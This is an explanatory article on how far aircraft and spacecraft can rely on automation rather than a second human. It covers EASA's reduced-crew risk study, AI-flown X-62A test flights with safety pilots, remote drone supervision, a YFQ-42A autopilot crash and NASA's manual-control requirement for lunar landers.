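If a lone pilot makes a fatal mistake on one flight in a million and a second pilot catches 90% of those mistakes, having two pilots cuts the risk to one in 10 million. Software that replaced the second pilot would have to catch as many mistakes, including ones its designers did not foresee.

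A common-cause failure can also disable both pilots. In 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 climbed with its cabin unpressurised, and lack of oxygen incapacitated both pilots. All 121 people on board died when the aircraft crashed in Greece.

### How the researchers assessed the risk

EASA commissioned a study from the Dutch and German aerospace research centres, NLR and DLR, and published the results in June 2025. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined 25 situations, from routine radio calls to fuel leaks and engine failures. For each, they compared what two pilots do now with what one pilot could do while the other slept, and asked whether any equipment or procedure would make up the difference. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

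The study tested whether eMCO would be as safe as current practice, which is a stricter standard than being safe enough. The method is good at finding tasks that nobody would be doing, but it does not produce an accident rate.

### How often pilots become incapacitated

Estimates of how often pilots become incapacitated differ enormously, mainly because researchers count different things. One widely used figure comes from US airlines in 1993–1998. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) gives it as 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours in one place and 0.45 per 10 million in another. The higher rate is almost certainly right, because the original study counted 39 incapacitations while US airlines flew between 80 and 90 million hours.

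Roelen and colleagues also report estimates for sudden and complete incapacitation. These come from the general population's rates of death and hospital admission for heart and circulatory disease, adjusted because pilots are healthier than average.

| Pilot's age | Low estimate, per million hours | High estimate, per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 25–44 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 45–54 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 55–64 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
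| 65–74 | 0.16 | 1.6 |

In the researchers' own survey of 6,300 European pilots, respondents reported taking control because a colleague was totally incapacitated about once per 10,000 flight hours on average. That is 100 times per million hours, over 200 times the US figure. They reported taking over because of subtle incapacitation, such as confusion or slow reactions, once per 1,667 hours.

These averages are probably much too high. The pilots answered from memory, a few gave extreme numbers, and those with an incident to report may have been more willing to take part. But the survey also covered problems that medical records miss. Of the 4,161 pilots who described a specific problem, 39% mentioned fatigue and another 28% mentioned stomach illness. Many of those who mentioned fatigue had fallen asleep or seen a colleague do so, and a pilot who falls asleep alone at the controls is as unavailable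 as one who has fainted.

US accident data from the 1980s suggest that a pilot's incapacitation is much less dangerous when there is a second pilot. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite 51 incapacitations on scheduled airline flights, and in every case the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. On charter and other on-demand flights there were 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, and every death was on a flight with a single pilot. The comparison may exaggerate the danger of flying alone, because a charter pilot who fell ill briefly and landed safely might never have entered the records. The aircraft also had nothing like Garmin's Autoland, but the difference is still too large to dismiss.

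The medical standard for airline pilots relies on the second pilot too. Under the "1% rule", pilots may keep flying if their chance of incapacitation is no more than 1% a year, or about one in a million per hour. The usual reasoning is that only a tenth of the flight is critical, because the aircraft is near the ground, and that the other pilot would fail to take over in one in 100 of those cases:

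0.000001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000000001

This is the one-in-a-billion standard for catastrophic failures. If the other pilot is asleep, the monitoring equipment, the autopilot and the wake-up call have to provide the extra factor of 1,000. Together they would have to fail in fewer than one in 1,000 incapacitations.

### Noticing that a lone pilot is ill

In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation, with an average of 90 seconds. Zon and Roelen used that average as the standard for a machine to match and found no system that reliably met it.

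Engineers can track a pilot's heartbeat, eyelids or brain activity, but sunglasses and changing light interfere with cameras, and movement disturbs wrist sensors. Making a monitor more sensitive helps it react sooner but causes more false alarms. If incapacitations occur once in a million hours and the monitor gives a false alarm once in 1,000 hours, it will wake the resting pilot unnecessarily 1,000 times for every incapacitation it detects. Pilots may also refuse to wear the equipment, and privacy law restricts the use of their medical data.

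Monitoring the pilot's use of the controls is less intrusive, but a healthy pilot may touch nothing for long stretches of the cruise. Railways deal with this problem by making the driver hold down a pedal or press a button regularly, but in a 2003 accident at Waterfall in Australia, the pedal stayed down even though the driver was incapacitated.

Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they would discover a sudden illness an average of seven and a half minutes after it began, and they might not notice that a pilot who was awake was confused. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

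The monitor's required reliability depends on how engineers classify a missed incapacitation. Roelen and colleagues class it as a "major" failure, which may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours. Sudden, complete incapacitation is already rarer than that, so an aircraft with no monitor could meet the limit for those cases. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), an article from the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), warns that a lone pilot's loss of consciousness might be catastrophic, in which case the limit would be 10,000 times lower.

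The milder rating makes sense only if the aircraft can reliably fly safely on its own until the other pilot arrives. After MCAS, a regulator should test that assumption before accepting the rating.

The aircraft can often fly itself. *Incapacitated Lufthansa Pilot Alone In The Cockpit, Report Says* (Dubois) describes a flight on which the autopilot flew for about ten minutes after a pilot who was alone in the cockpit became incapacitated. Nothing else went wrong, and an unrelated emergency in that time would have been very unlikely. If one occurs every 100,000 hours, the chance of one in any given ten minutes is one in 600,000.

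The greater danger is a single event that disables the pilot and requires a quick response. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time. Zon and Roelen assume that any aircraft approved for eMCO would have an automatic emergency descent like Garmin's.

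### Waking the other pilot

People think slowly and can be confused after waking, a state called sleep inertia. It can last up to 35 minutes, and people are bad at judging when it has passed. EASA's guidance on controlled rest already recommends 20 minutes of recovery before the pilot takes control.

Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, tested sleep inertia in five crews in an A320 simulator. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m., and the first officer could sleep in the cockpit from 6.30. Two crews completed a two-and-a-half-hour rest segment, in which the first officers slept for an average of 99 minutes. In the other three, the captain had to wake the first officer after 67 minutes because the destination airport had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later.

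The crews with a newly woken pilot dealt with the engine fire about as fast as the others, who faced it some 40 minutes after the rest segment. With only five crews, though, the experiment could easily have missed a large effect on speed. One of the three woken pilots felt unfit to help and responsibly stayed out, so the captain had to do everything alone during the fire.

The pilots who were supposed to stay awake also had problems. Four of the five crews reported high fatigue during the segment, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The early start must have contributed, but many long-haul flights are overnight too.

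The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in for the whole segment, but healthy pilots go on average only a little more than two hours between toilet visits. A pilot who can't wait has to wake their colleague and leave while that colleague is still groggy. Zon and Roelen point out that neither pilot is then fully available.

### What pilots decided alone

In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) had nine crews fly two scenarios in an A350 simulator. In one, a passenger became seriously ill while bad weather closed Lisbon, the obvious place to land. In the other, one hydraulic system failed, and the second failed just as the resting pilot got back to the cockpit. The resting pilots had not slept, so to represent sleep inertia, under the procedure they could not help until 15 minutes after the call to return.

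The lone pilots coped with the workload fairly well. On a scale from 0 to 10, their median rating for mental demand was 3.0 with the ill passenger and 7.9 with the hydraulic failures, though individual ratings for the failures spanned the whole scale. All nine pilots carried out the aircraft's failure instructions alone.

The lone pilots' decisions were less reassuring. In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot chose where to divert without waiting for the captain, and the crew later changed four of those choices. One pilot headed for Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed, and found the mistake only when reviewing the decision with the captain.

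The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show that two pilots would have chosen better from the start. A captain who had returned early in another run also picked Lisbon at first and missed the same notice. Changing a diversion also doesn't prove that the original choice was dangerous. But the trial shows what a cross-check is for, and Zon and Roelen found no equipment or procedure that could replace it.

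Waiting for the second opinion also has a drawback. With both hydraulic systems failing, one pilot kept flying towards Iceland until the captain could take part, which left fewer airports within easy reach.

The published record of the trial shows that in 11 of the 18 runs, the returning captain began to use the aircraft's systems or join in decisions before the full 15 minutes had passed. These captains had not been asleep, so they had little reason to wait. But a captain who has just woken to a double hydraulic failure would feel the same pressure to act, and might wrongly believe they were fit to.

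### "Not demonstrated" does not mean "unsafe"

Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The main gaps were in detecting incapacitation, cross-checking and sleep inertia.

The study did not find that eMCO would cause more accidents. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. The simulator crews used present-day cockpits and a procedure the researchers invented for the experiment. eMCO might also have benefits that the study could not measure, such as better-rested pilots at landing.

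The study identified specific jobs the second pilot does now that have no proven replacement. The people who want to remove that pilot have to supply evidence that doing so is safe, because passengers would bear the risk of a mistake.

Comparing the proposed aircraft with today's may also unfairly favor eMCO. Automatic emergency descents and better failure displays would help two pilots as well as one. If airlines could fit the same equipment and keep both pilots at the controls, eMCO should have to match that safer alternative.

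SiPO is harder to justify. If the pilot became incapacitated near the ground, a monitor would have to detect it almost instantly, and the aircraft would then have to complete or abandon the take-off, choose an airport and land. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that such an aircraft would in practice need to be capable of autonomous flight. The pilot would then be useful mainly for making unforeseen decisions, probably after hours of watching a machine do everything else, which is the kind of problem Bainbridge described.

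Regulators already allow a single pilot to fly some small business jets, such as the Pilatus PC-24. They accept a lower standard of safety for small aircraft, partly because fewer people would die in a crash, so this practice does not show that one pilot could safely fly an airliner.

### A second pilot locked out of the cockpit

A second pilot can help only if they can reach the controls. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked him out and set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. During the descent of about ten minutes, the captain called, knocked and tried to break down the door. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA concluded that the co-pilot had crashed it deliberately.

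Airlines strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001. Crew members outside can enter an emergency code if the pilots are unconscious. A pilot inside can block the code, in case a hijacker has forced someone to reveal it. Both features are sensible, but together they let whoever is inside keep everyone else out. On the Lufthansa flight that Dubois describes, the captain had to use the emergency code, and the sick co-pilot managed to open the door before the lock released.

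The A320's envelope protections did not stop the Germanwings co-pilot because he never approached their limits. The autopilot flew a controlled descent, and the terrain warning system could only sound an alert to pull up. An automatic recovery like the one on the F-16 might have saved the aircraft, but only if he could not cancel it.

A recovery that no pilot can cancel would create a different danger, because the crew couldn't stop it if it acted on false data. The Lufthansa crew whose A321 dived near Bilbao in 2014 had to disable a protection for that reason. The argument for giving crews final authority assumes that they want to land safely, but designers can't give honest crews the power to disable a protection without also giving it to the rare pilot who wants to crash.

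Designers could require both pilots to agree before the aircraft cancels a recovery. This would stop a single suicidal pilot and still let both pilots together overrule a faulty computer. The rule would not work if one pilot was asleep, locked out or unconscious, so eMCO would weaken this protection and SiPO would remove it.

Days after the Germanwings crash, EASA recommended that airlines always keep two people in the cockpit, with a cabin crew member filling in for an absent pilot. In 2016 it let airlines decide after assessing the risk. Medical screening is not a dependable substitute for a second person in the cockpit. Roelen and colleagues cite research suggesting that examiners miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots hide them for fear of losing their licences. The Germanwings co-pilot had hidden his illness from his employer.

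Zon and Roelen considered bombs, hijackers and unruly passengers in their security scenario, but not a pilot who intends to crash. Deliberate crashes by pilots are very rare, so eMCO might not noticeably change their number. But eMCO would routinely leave one pilot effectively alone for hours, and an assessment of equivalent safety should take that into account.

### What manufacturers, pilots and regulators want

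Airbus, Dassault and Embraer took part in the study's consultation. Airbus presented eMCO in 2022 as an ambition for long-haul flights. Its design aims included managing incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload, helping with system failures and allowing a safe toilet break. These aims match most of the gaps the researchers later identified, but they could not assess how Airbus would achieve these aims.

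Manufacturers would gain from selling aircraft that need fewer pilots, but Zon and Roelen expected no economic benefit because they assumed regulators would keep the current limits on crews' working hours. This assumption is odd because airlines would save money mainly by flying longer routes with two pilots instead of three or four. If regulators did relax the limits, fatigue would matter even more.

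The safety arguments of pilots' unions deserve an answer, even though the unions have an obvious interest in keeping two jobs in every cockpit. Before anyone introduces eMCO, ALPA wants reliable monitoring and alerting, and automation that keeps the aircraft safe until the resting pilot can take over. This is its main demand, and it largely agrees with the study's findings. Roelen and colleagues, like ALPA, also call for a new way of assessing pilots' medical risk. Under present EU rules, pilots aged 60 to 64 and pilots whose medical certificates require a qualified co-pilot could not fly eMCO segments.

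EASA has to decide whether to permit the change. It commissioned the research and had also opened a rulemaking task on eMCO. It was clearly nervous about the publicity. Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final report on stakeholder engagement*, records that EASA asked the researchers to stop promoting their project website and decided they should not present the work at public events. The reports are public, however, and each carries a notice that it gives the researchers' opinions and does not bind EASA.

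The reports list what manufacturers would need before eMCO could be reconsidered: a monitor that detects illness and drowsiness as well as a colleague does, an autopilot that keeps working through system failures, some substitute for cross-checking, and a realistic procedure for a pilot who has just woken up. Work on parts of this continues. CORDIS, the EU's database of publicly funded research, describes RESPONSE, a project on assistance for reduced crews and on autonomous systems that could support a flight whose only pilot is incapacitated.

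## Aircraft flown by AI or from the ground, with a human standing by

In some aircraft, software flies the aircraft and a person stands by to step in if something goes wrong. That person may be a safety pilot on board, who can feel the aircraft move and reach the controls, or a supervisor on the ground, who needs a radio link both to notice a problem and to correct it.

### How an AI's commands reach the controls

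Most of the public evidence about AI with a safety pilot comes from the X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16 that also flew the Guardrails tests. In 2023, AI flew the X-62A in dogfights (close-range mock combat) against an F-16 with a human pilot, according to *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) from DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency.

The AI learned to dogfight through billions of simulations that rewarded good moves. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the AI consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so engineers had to add them before the live flights.

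*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a safety analysis of a proposed formation-flying test, traces an AI's commands through the X-62A or a similar Learjet:

1. The neural network receives the positions and motion of its own aircraft and the one it is following. It sends out commands for pitch, roll, yaw and speed.
2. A run-time assurance filter checks whether those commands would take the aircraft out of the test area or too close to the other aircraft. If so, it substitutes the nearest safe command.
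3. A selector passes either the filtered command or the safety pilot's command to the aircraft.
4. A separate monitor watches speed, angle of attack and other limits. If the aircraft breaks one, or the pilot asks for control, the monitor switches the selector to the pilot.

The real X-62A has at least one more layer of software between the command and the control surfaces. Singletary and colleagues explain that in the Guardrails tests, Lockheed Martin's software turned a g-load command into a pitch rate, and lower-level software worked out how far to move each surface.

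According to Calspan (2022), which helps to operate the aircraft, the test system runs alongside the F-16's original flight computer. A safety pilot who takes over is therefore flying a familiar aeroplane with a long service record, whereas the pilots on Air France 447 had to take over an aircraft with missing protections and faulty speed readings.

The Air Current reports that the monitor dates from the late 1990s and checks more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the AI, steadies the aircraft and gives the safety pilot control. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, found the trips disconcerting because "things still look like they're going bad initially". But he trusted them enough to call every AI flight low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary flying in an F-16.

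In the design from the 2022 analysis, the pilot's request for control goes through the same monitor that makes the automatic switch, so one fault in the monitor could block both. The Air Force says the real safety pilots can disengage the AI independently, which would avoid this problem.

### What "never had to take over" means

AI flew the X-62A on 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Defense News (2024) reports 21 flights by September 2023. Two pilots were on board to watch the systems and switch between AI agents, and they never had to take over.

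Kohler (2024), writing for the Air Force in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, makes the narrower claim that the pilots did not use the safety switch during the dogfights. Published accounts also differ on whether the 21 flights include the dogfights or came before them.

In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft during a simulated fight, and FlightGlobal reports that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes eight flights in which the AI used data from a real onboard sensor to intercept a live target 27 times.

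This is a good record for a new technology, but it is weak evidence about how often pilots would need to take over from the AI. Even if they had to take over on 13% of flights on average, there would be about a 5% chance of 21 flights without a takeover. Kohler also says that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of the 21 flights, so the flights did not all test the same system. Any of those changes could have removed a fault or added one.

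None of these accounts gives the number of times a safety trip disconnected the AI. A trip hands control to the pilot automatically, and it is unclear whether officials would count that as the pilot taking over. The number of trips matters more than the number of times a pilot switched the AI off when judging how the AI would perform alone.

If the flights resembled the test in the 2022 analysis, they also covered a narrow range of conditions. In that analysis, the safety pilot flies the aircraft to the test area and between tests, and the AI flies only by day, in clear weather, with no other traffic nearby. These precautions are sensible, but they exclude much of what makes ordinary flying difficult.

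The flights also do not show that a safety pilot would have succeeded if needed. Kohler reports that the dogfighting aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart, and no pilot could have noticed and corrected a wrong turn in that time. Safety at that point depended on the AI and on the planning. The team had started with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to head-on passes.

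Col. James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said in a statement quoted by The Debrief that the AI broke none of the training rules, which also set safe behaviour for human pilots. This is a better sign than the absence of a rescue, because a pilot can break a rule without coming close to an accident. However, DARPA (2023) acknowledged that the first live flights had differed in some ways from the simulations, as its team expected.

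The programme's manager, Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, told Defense News that the purpose was to show "we can safely test these AI agents". The flights showed that, but it would take far more flying to find out whether the agents are safe without the safety pilot.

### Civil test flights

Joby, a Californian company developing electric air taxis, has an automatic flight system called Superpilot. In 2025 Joby tested it around Hawaii on a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine utility aircraft, during a US Air Force exercise. The company reported more than 40 hours of autonomous flight, with people supervising mostly from Guam, over 3,000 miles away.

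Forty hours without an intervention would rule out only failure rates above about one in 13 hours, at 95% confidence. As with Auto GCAS, flight hours alone could not show that the system meets the airliner standard for catastrophic failures.

Flight hours are also a poor measure of difficulty. Ordinary autopilots already handle long cruises over the sea, so most of those hours may have tested little new. Companies would tell the public more by reporting how many take-offs, landings, route changes and equipment failures the software handled, and every time the safety pilot or the aircraft disengaged it. They should also give the reason for each disengagement, since some can be mere precautions.

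### Supervising from the ground

A supervisor on the ground sees the aircraft's instrument readings and camera video through a control link, which also carries commands to the aircraft. Near the airfield, the link can run directly from an antenna to the aircraft with almost no delay. Beyond the horizon, it usually goes through a satellite.

A signal relayed through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 22,000 miles up, takes at least a quarter of a second to arrive. The supervisor on the ground sees what happened a quarter of a second ago, and a command takes another quarter of a second to reach the aircraft. Computers and video processing add more delay. The total hardly matters when choosing a new route, but someone hand-flying a landing in gusty wind would be correcting an error that had already changed, and these late corrections can make the aircraft swing more and more.

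The US Air Force splits the work of flying its MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, between two crews. A local crew handles takeoff and landing, and another crew, perhaps in the United States, flies the mission.

Another solution is to have the aircraft fly itself under a supervisor's commands. The Air Force is buying two models of semi-autonomous jet, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to accompany crewed fighters. In a test of one, the General Atomics YFQ-42A, the operator switched on the autonomy software from a ground console and then sent it commands for more than four hours, according to UAS Vision's *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone with Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight*. DroneXL (2025) quotes an executive at Anduril, which makes the rival YFQ-44A, as saying there is "no operator with a stick and throttle" behind the scenes. Signal delay matters much less with this approach, but the supervisor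 also has less control and may be unable to fly the aircraft if its own controls malfunction.

Because links also fail, engineers give the aircraft a plan for a lost link, such as flying to a chosen point, circling while it tries to reconnect, and then returning to land. In the United States, the aircraft can also set its transponder to 7400 so that controllers know it has lost its link. Someone has to keep the plan up to date, since a route that was safe at take-off may lead into a thunderstorm three hours later.

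Losing the link is most dangerous when the fault that cuts it also damages the aircraft, as an electrical failure might. The supervisor then can't help when help is most needed, so the onboard automation has to be able to handle the fault alone.

Much of the economic appeal of remote supervision comes from having one person look after several aircraft. Suppose each aircraft needs attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. While a supervisor of two aircraft is helping one, the other will also need help 5% of the time. With ten aircraft, at least one of the other nine will need help 37% of the time.

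In practice, all ten aircraft may need help at once, for example if a storm closes an airport or they share a software fault. If the supervisor spends two minutes on each, the last would wait 18 minutes. One supervisor for ten aircraft is therefore reasonable only if each can remain safe for 18 minutes without help.

### Do aircraft without pilots crash more often?

The US Air Force publishes the rate of Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours for each type of aircraft. A Class A mishap is an accident that kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft (small drones excepted), or costs more than a set amount. The Predator, an early armed drone, has had a much higher rate over its life than the F-16 fighter. The Predator's successor, the Reaper, has had a rate much closer to the F-16's.

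The aircraft do very different jobs, so the difference isn't a good measure of the value of having a pilot on board. General Atomics, which makes both drones, counts about 9.3 million hours in nearly 700,000 flights on its standard autopilot, or some 13 hours per flight. Take-off and landing are the riskiest parts of many flights, and a long flight spreads that risk over more hours. If every flight had a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident, 13-hour flights would produce about 0.8 accidents per 100,000 hours, while flights of an hour and a half, which is closer to a fighter's, would produce 6.7. A fighter also spends many of its hours in hard manoeuvres, while a Reaper mostly cruises.

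Designers also accept more risk when nobody is on board. The Reaper has only one engine, but an engine failure doesn't endanger a crew on board. The U.S. Air Force investigated the loss of a Reaper in 2025. Its engine failed after a 19-hour mission, on the aircraft's first flight since mechanics had replaced the engine. The aircraft automatically tried to restart the engine within five seconds and then tried again, but both attempts failed. The remote crew was at a base in South Dakota. A pilot on board might have done no better, so it would be a mistake to count this loss as a failure of remote control.

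People on the ground cause some losses. Air Combat Command's *Pilot error leads to MQ-9A crash* reports that pilot error caused a Reaper to crash beyond the end of a runway in Africa in February 2024, while a local crew was remotely controlling its takeoff.

The cost threshold also distorts the comparison. The military raised it from $2 million to $2.5 million in late 2019, so the same damage could count as Class A one year and not the next. Cheap drones can crash without appearing in the figures. The two Reapers cost $23.6 million and $25.8 million and hurt nobody, yet each would count the same as a crash that killed its crew. For these reasons, the rates can help track whether one type of aircraft is getting safer, but they don't measure how many accidents an onboard pilot prevents.

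### The loss of a YFQ-42A

A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from General Atomics' airport in the California desert at about 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *General Atomics CCA Crashes in California, Test Flights Paused*. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss.

General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the accident together. In *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the company attributed the accident to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". It changed the software and announced the return to flight on 21 May.

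The autopilot was new. *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) quotes David Alexander, the president of the company's aircraft business, as saying it had made "like 43 flights". General Atomics' well-tried standard autopilot was designed for aircraft that do not manoeuvre hard. The new one uses non-linear inversion, which calculates the control movements needed to produce a desired manoeuvre.

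A simplified version for pitch shows why weight and balance matter. The autopilot knows the pitch acceleration *a* it wants, and has to find the control movement *δ* that will produce it:

*δ* = (*Ia* − *M*)/*E*

Here *I* is the aircraft's resistance to pitching, *M* is the turning force already acting on it, and *E* is the extra turning force from each degree of control movement. *I* and *M* both depend on where the weight is. Suppose a 10,000-pound aircraft's centre of gravity is three inches further back than the autopilot calculates. In level flight, lift adds 2,500 pound-feet of nose-up turning force that the autopilot has left out of *M*, so it moves the controls by the wrong amount.

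Autopilots normally measure how the aircraft responds and correct for part of such an error. But just after take-off, the aircraft is flying slowly, so its control surfaces have less effect, and there is little height in which to make the correction. General Atomics has not said which way its figures were wrong or how the aircraft moved before it crashed.

The AI did not cause the YFQ-42A crash. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*, the autopilot is separate from the "AI pilot", the mission software that chooses manoeuvres for the autopilot to fly. The X-62A's unproven AI gives commands to well-proven flight controls, but the YFQ-42A's flight controls were unproven, and even an AI that chose every manoeuvre correctly would have depended on them.

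It seems unlikely that a human could have saved the aircraft, though the company has not published the times and heights needed to say so with confidence. Neither announcement mentions an attempt. An aircraft 300 feet up that starts to sink at 50 feet per second hits the ground in six seconds. The private pilots in Beringer and Harris's simulator took over ten seconds on average to respond to a runaway trim, even though they were sitting in the cockpit.

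A faster supervisor might not have helped either. Seapower reported before the crash that the YFQ-42A had already made push-button automatic take-offs. If the supervisor could only tell the autopilot where to go, any command to climb would have passed through the same faulty calculation. Even a pilot on board would have needed a way to bypass the autopilot, like the original flight computer on the X-62A. Alexander's description suggests that the envelope protections would not have been an independent backup, because engineers have to program them into the autopilot too.

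The most dependable way to prevent this crash was to find the error on the ground. A simpler backup controller that did not need accurate weight and balance figures could also have prevented it.

With one crash in 43 flights, the 95% confidence interval for the risk of a crash is between one in 1,700 and one in eight per flight. An autopilot with a true crash risk of one in 43 per flight would still have a 61% chance of completing 21 flights without a crash, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the X-62A's record.

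Col. Timothy Helfrich, who is in charge of buying the Air Force's fighters, defended its approach, saying the programme was set up to learn, even by "failing forward". That attitude is reasonable for a test aircraft flying over a desert with nobody on board, but it would be unacceptable for an aircraft carrying passengers. The programme has moved quickly since. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that by 30 November 2026 the Air Force had ordered both Collaborative Combat Aircraft into production and a YFQ-42A had fired its first missile.

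### What regulators require of the standby human

Neither the United States nor the European Union lets an airline replace its cockpit crew with a supervisor on the ground. The two-pilot rules for airliners apply to cargo flights as well as passenger flights. Some small cargo aircraft, such as the Caravan, may fly with one pilot, but that pilot has to be on board unless the regulator specially approves another arrangement.

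The US rules for drones under 55 pounds require a licensed remote pilot who can direct the aircraft, and normally forbid one person to fly more than one at a time. Delivery companies need special permission to exceed these limits. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for routine flights out of the operator's sight. The proposal covered drones of up to 1,320 pounds, including cargo flights but not passenger flights. The drones would mostly fly themselves, and the people overseeing them would not need a pilot's licence.

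The EU sorts drone flights by risk. The strictest category covers any flight carrying people, or cargo that would be especially dangerous in a crash. It requires a certified aircraft, a certified operator and a licence for the remote pilot, if there is one. Many other cargo flights can go ahead with an authorisation based on a risk assessment, which must cover what happens if the control link fails.

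EU law also defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. By that definition, a drone is not autonomous if a supervisor can send it commands, however little the supervisor does. The definition is legally clear but less useful for judging safety, because a supervisor who can send commands may still be too late, as was probably true of the YFQ-42A.

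## Manual control of crewed spacecraft: NASA's disagreement with SpaceX over the lunar lander

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to travel each way between Earth and the Moon, so a supervisor on Earth could do almost nothing to save a spacecraft in the last seconds of a landing. Only the astronauts on board could override the computer in time, and NASA requires the spacecraft to let them.

NASA plans to return astronauts to the Moon in 2028 under its Artemis programme, in a lander built by either SpaceX or Blue Origin. In March 2026 NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the agency's internal watchdog, reported that NASA and SpaceX disagreed about whether the company's lander, a version of Starship, gives the crew enough control. Neither company has yet flown its crewed lander to the Moon, so there is no record of how reliably the onboard computers land it or how well a crew could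 take over.

### What counts as manual control

NASA's (2023) technical standard for human-rating requires that the crew be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and attitude (the direction it points) by hand. Human-rating is the process of showing that a spacecraft is safe enough to carry people. The standard allows an exception for the climb through Earth's atmosphere, when a small departure from the planned path could break or overheat the rocket. Manual control would not help during this phase if the crew could only follow the computer's guidance.

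NASA's stated reason is that control of the flight path is "a fundamental element of crew survival". In the standard, NASA also accepts that it is very hard to prove complex software will never behave dangerously, so the spacecraft needs a way to cope if it does.

An automatic landing system has to do two jobs. Guidance works out where the spacecraft should go, and flight control turns that into thruster firings and engine settings. The standard grades manual control by how much of this the crew can bypass:

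- In the most robust design, the crew fly through an independent flight control system, which still works if the normal guidance, navigation and flight control have failed.
- In the minimum design, the crew bypass guidance but use the normal flight control system, and can fly any path it is capable of.
- A design that only lets the crew choose from options offered by the automatic guidance does not count.

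By this definition, an airline pilot who selects a new heading on the autopilot is not flying manually.

The standard also requires that the crew be able to override high-level automation, unless the switch to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. A single accidental action by an operator must not cause a catastrophe, even after some other system has failed. The crew must have displays, windows or video good enough to fly by. Test pilots rate the spacecraft's handling from 1 (best) to 10, and NASA normally requires a rating of 1 to 3.

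### The dispute since March 2026

According to ArcaMax, the OIG wrote that NASA and SpaceX disagree on whether the company is "meeting the intent" of the requirement. That suggests the dispute is over how much control is enough. The Space Review's *The Mars Tax*, an opinion piece critical of Starship, describes the disagreement the same way.

The OIG also reported that NASA's tracking of the risk showed a "worsening trend". *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) quotes the OIG's warning about the critical design review, when engineers settle the detailed design. If NASA and SpaceX had not agreed by then, the review could "lock in automation as the only available landing method" or force expensive late changes. The OIG thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask NASA to waive the requirement. Blue Origin had not yet made its key decisions about manual control.

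SpaceX does not appear to have answered the criticism in public. Jessica Jensen, a SpaceX vice president, has argued more generally that the lander draws on years of experience with the Falcon 9 rocket and flights to the International Space Station, according to Starlust's *Moon landers for Artemis III*. New Space Economy, summarising the audit, reports that NASA has lent staff to the lander companies to help with several problems, including the design of manual controls.

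The disagreement was still open in May 2026, according to NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon*. At the time of the audit, NASA expected Blue Origin's critical design review in July 2026 and SpaceX's in August. The milestone charts in Creech's *NASA'S Human Landing System* begin in the last quarter of 2026. Blue Origin's chart includes a critical design review for the 2028 landing. SpaceX's chart shows none, which could mean that the review has taken place or that the chart omits it. Neither NASA nor SpaceX seems to have announced a settlement or a waiver.

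NASA may not need Starship for the first landing. In October 2026, CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported that the agency would wait for test results before choosing between Starship and Blue Origin's lander. But Blue Origin has to meet the same manual control requirement, so choosing its lander would not remove the problem.

### The Crew Dragon waiver

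NASA has waived its manual-control requirement for SpaceX before, for Crew Dragon, the capsule that carries astronauts to the space station. ArcaMax reports that the capsule has made all its dockings there automatically. NASA OIG counts 12 completed crewed missions since NASA certified the capsule in 2020. The waiver can't have removed manual flying altogether, because the first crew tested steering the capsule by touchscreen near the station.

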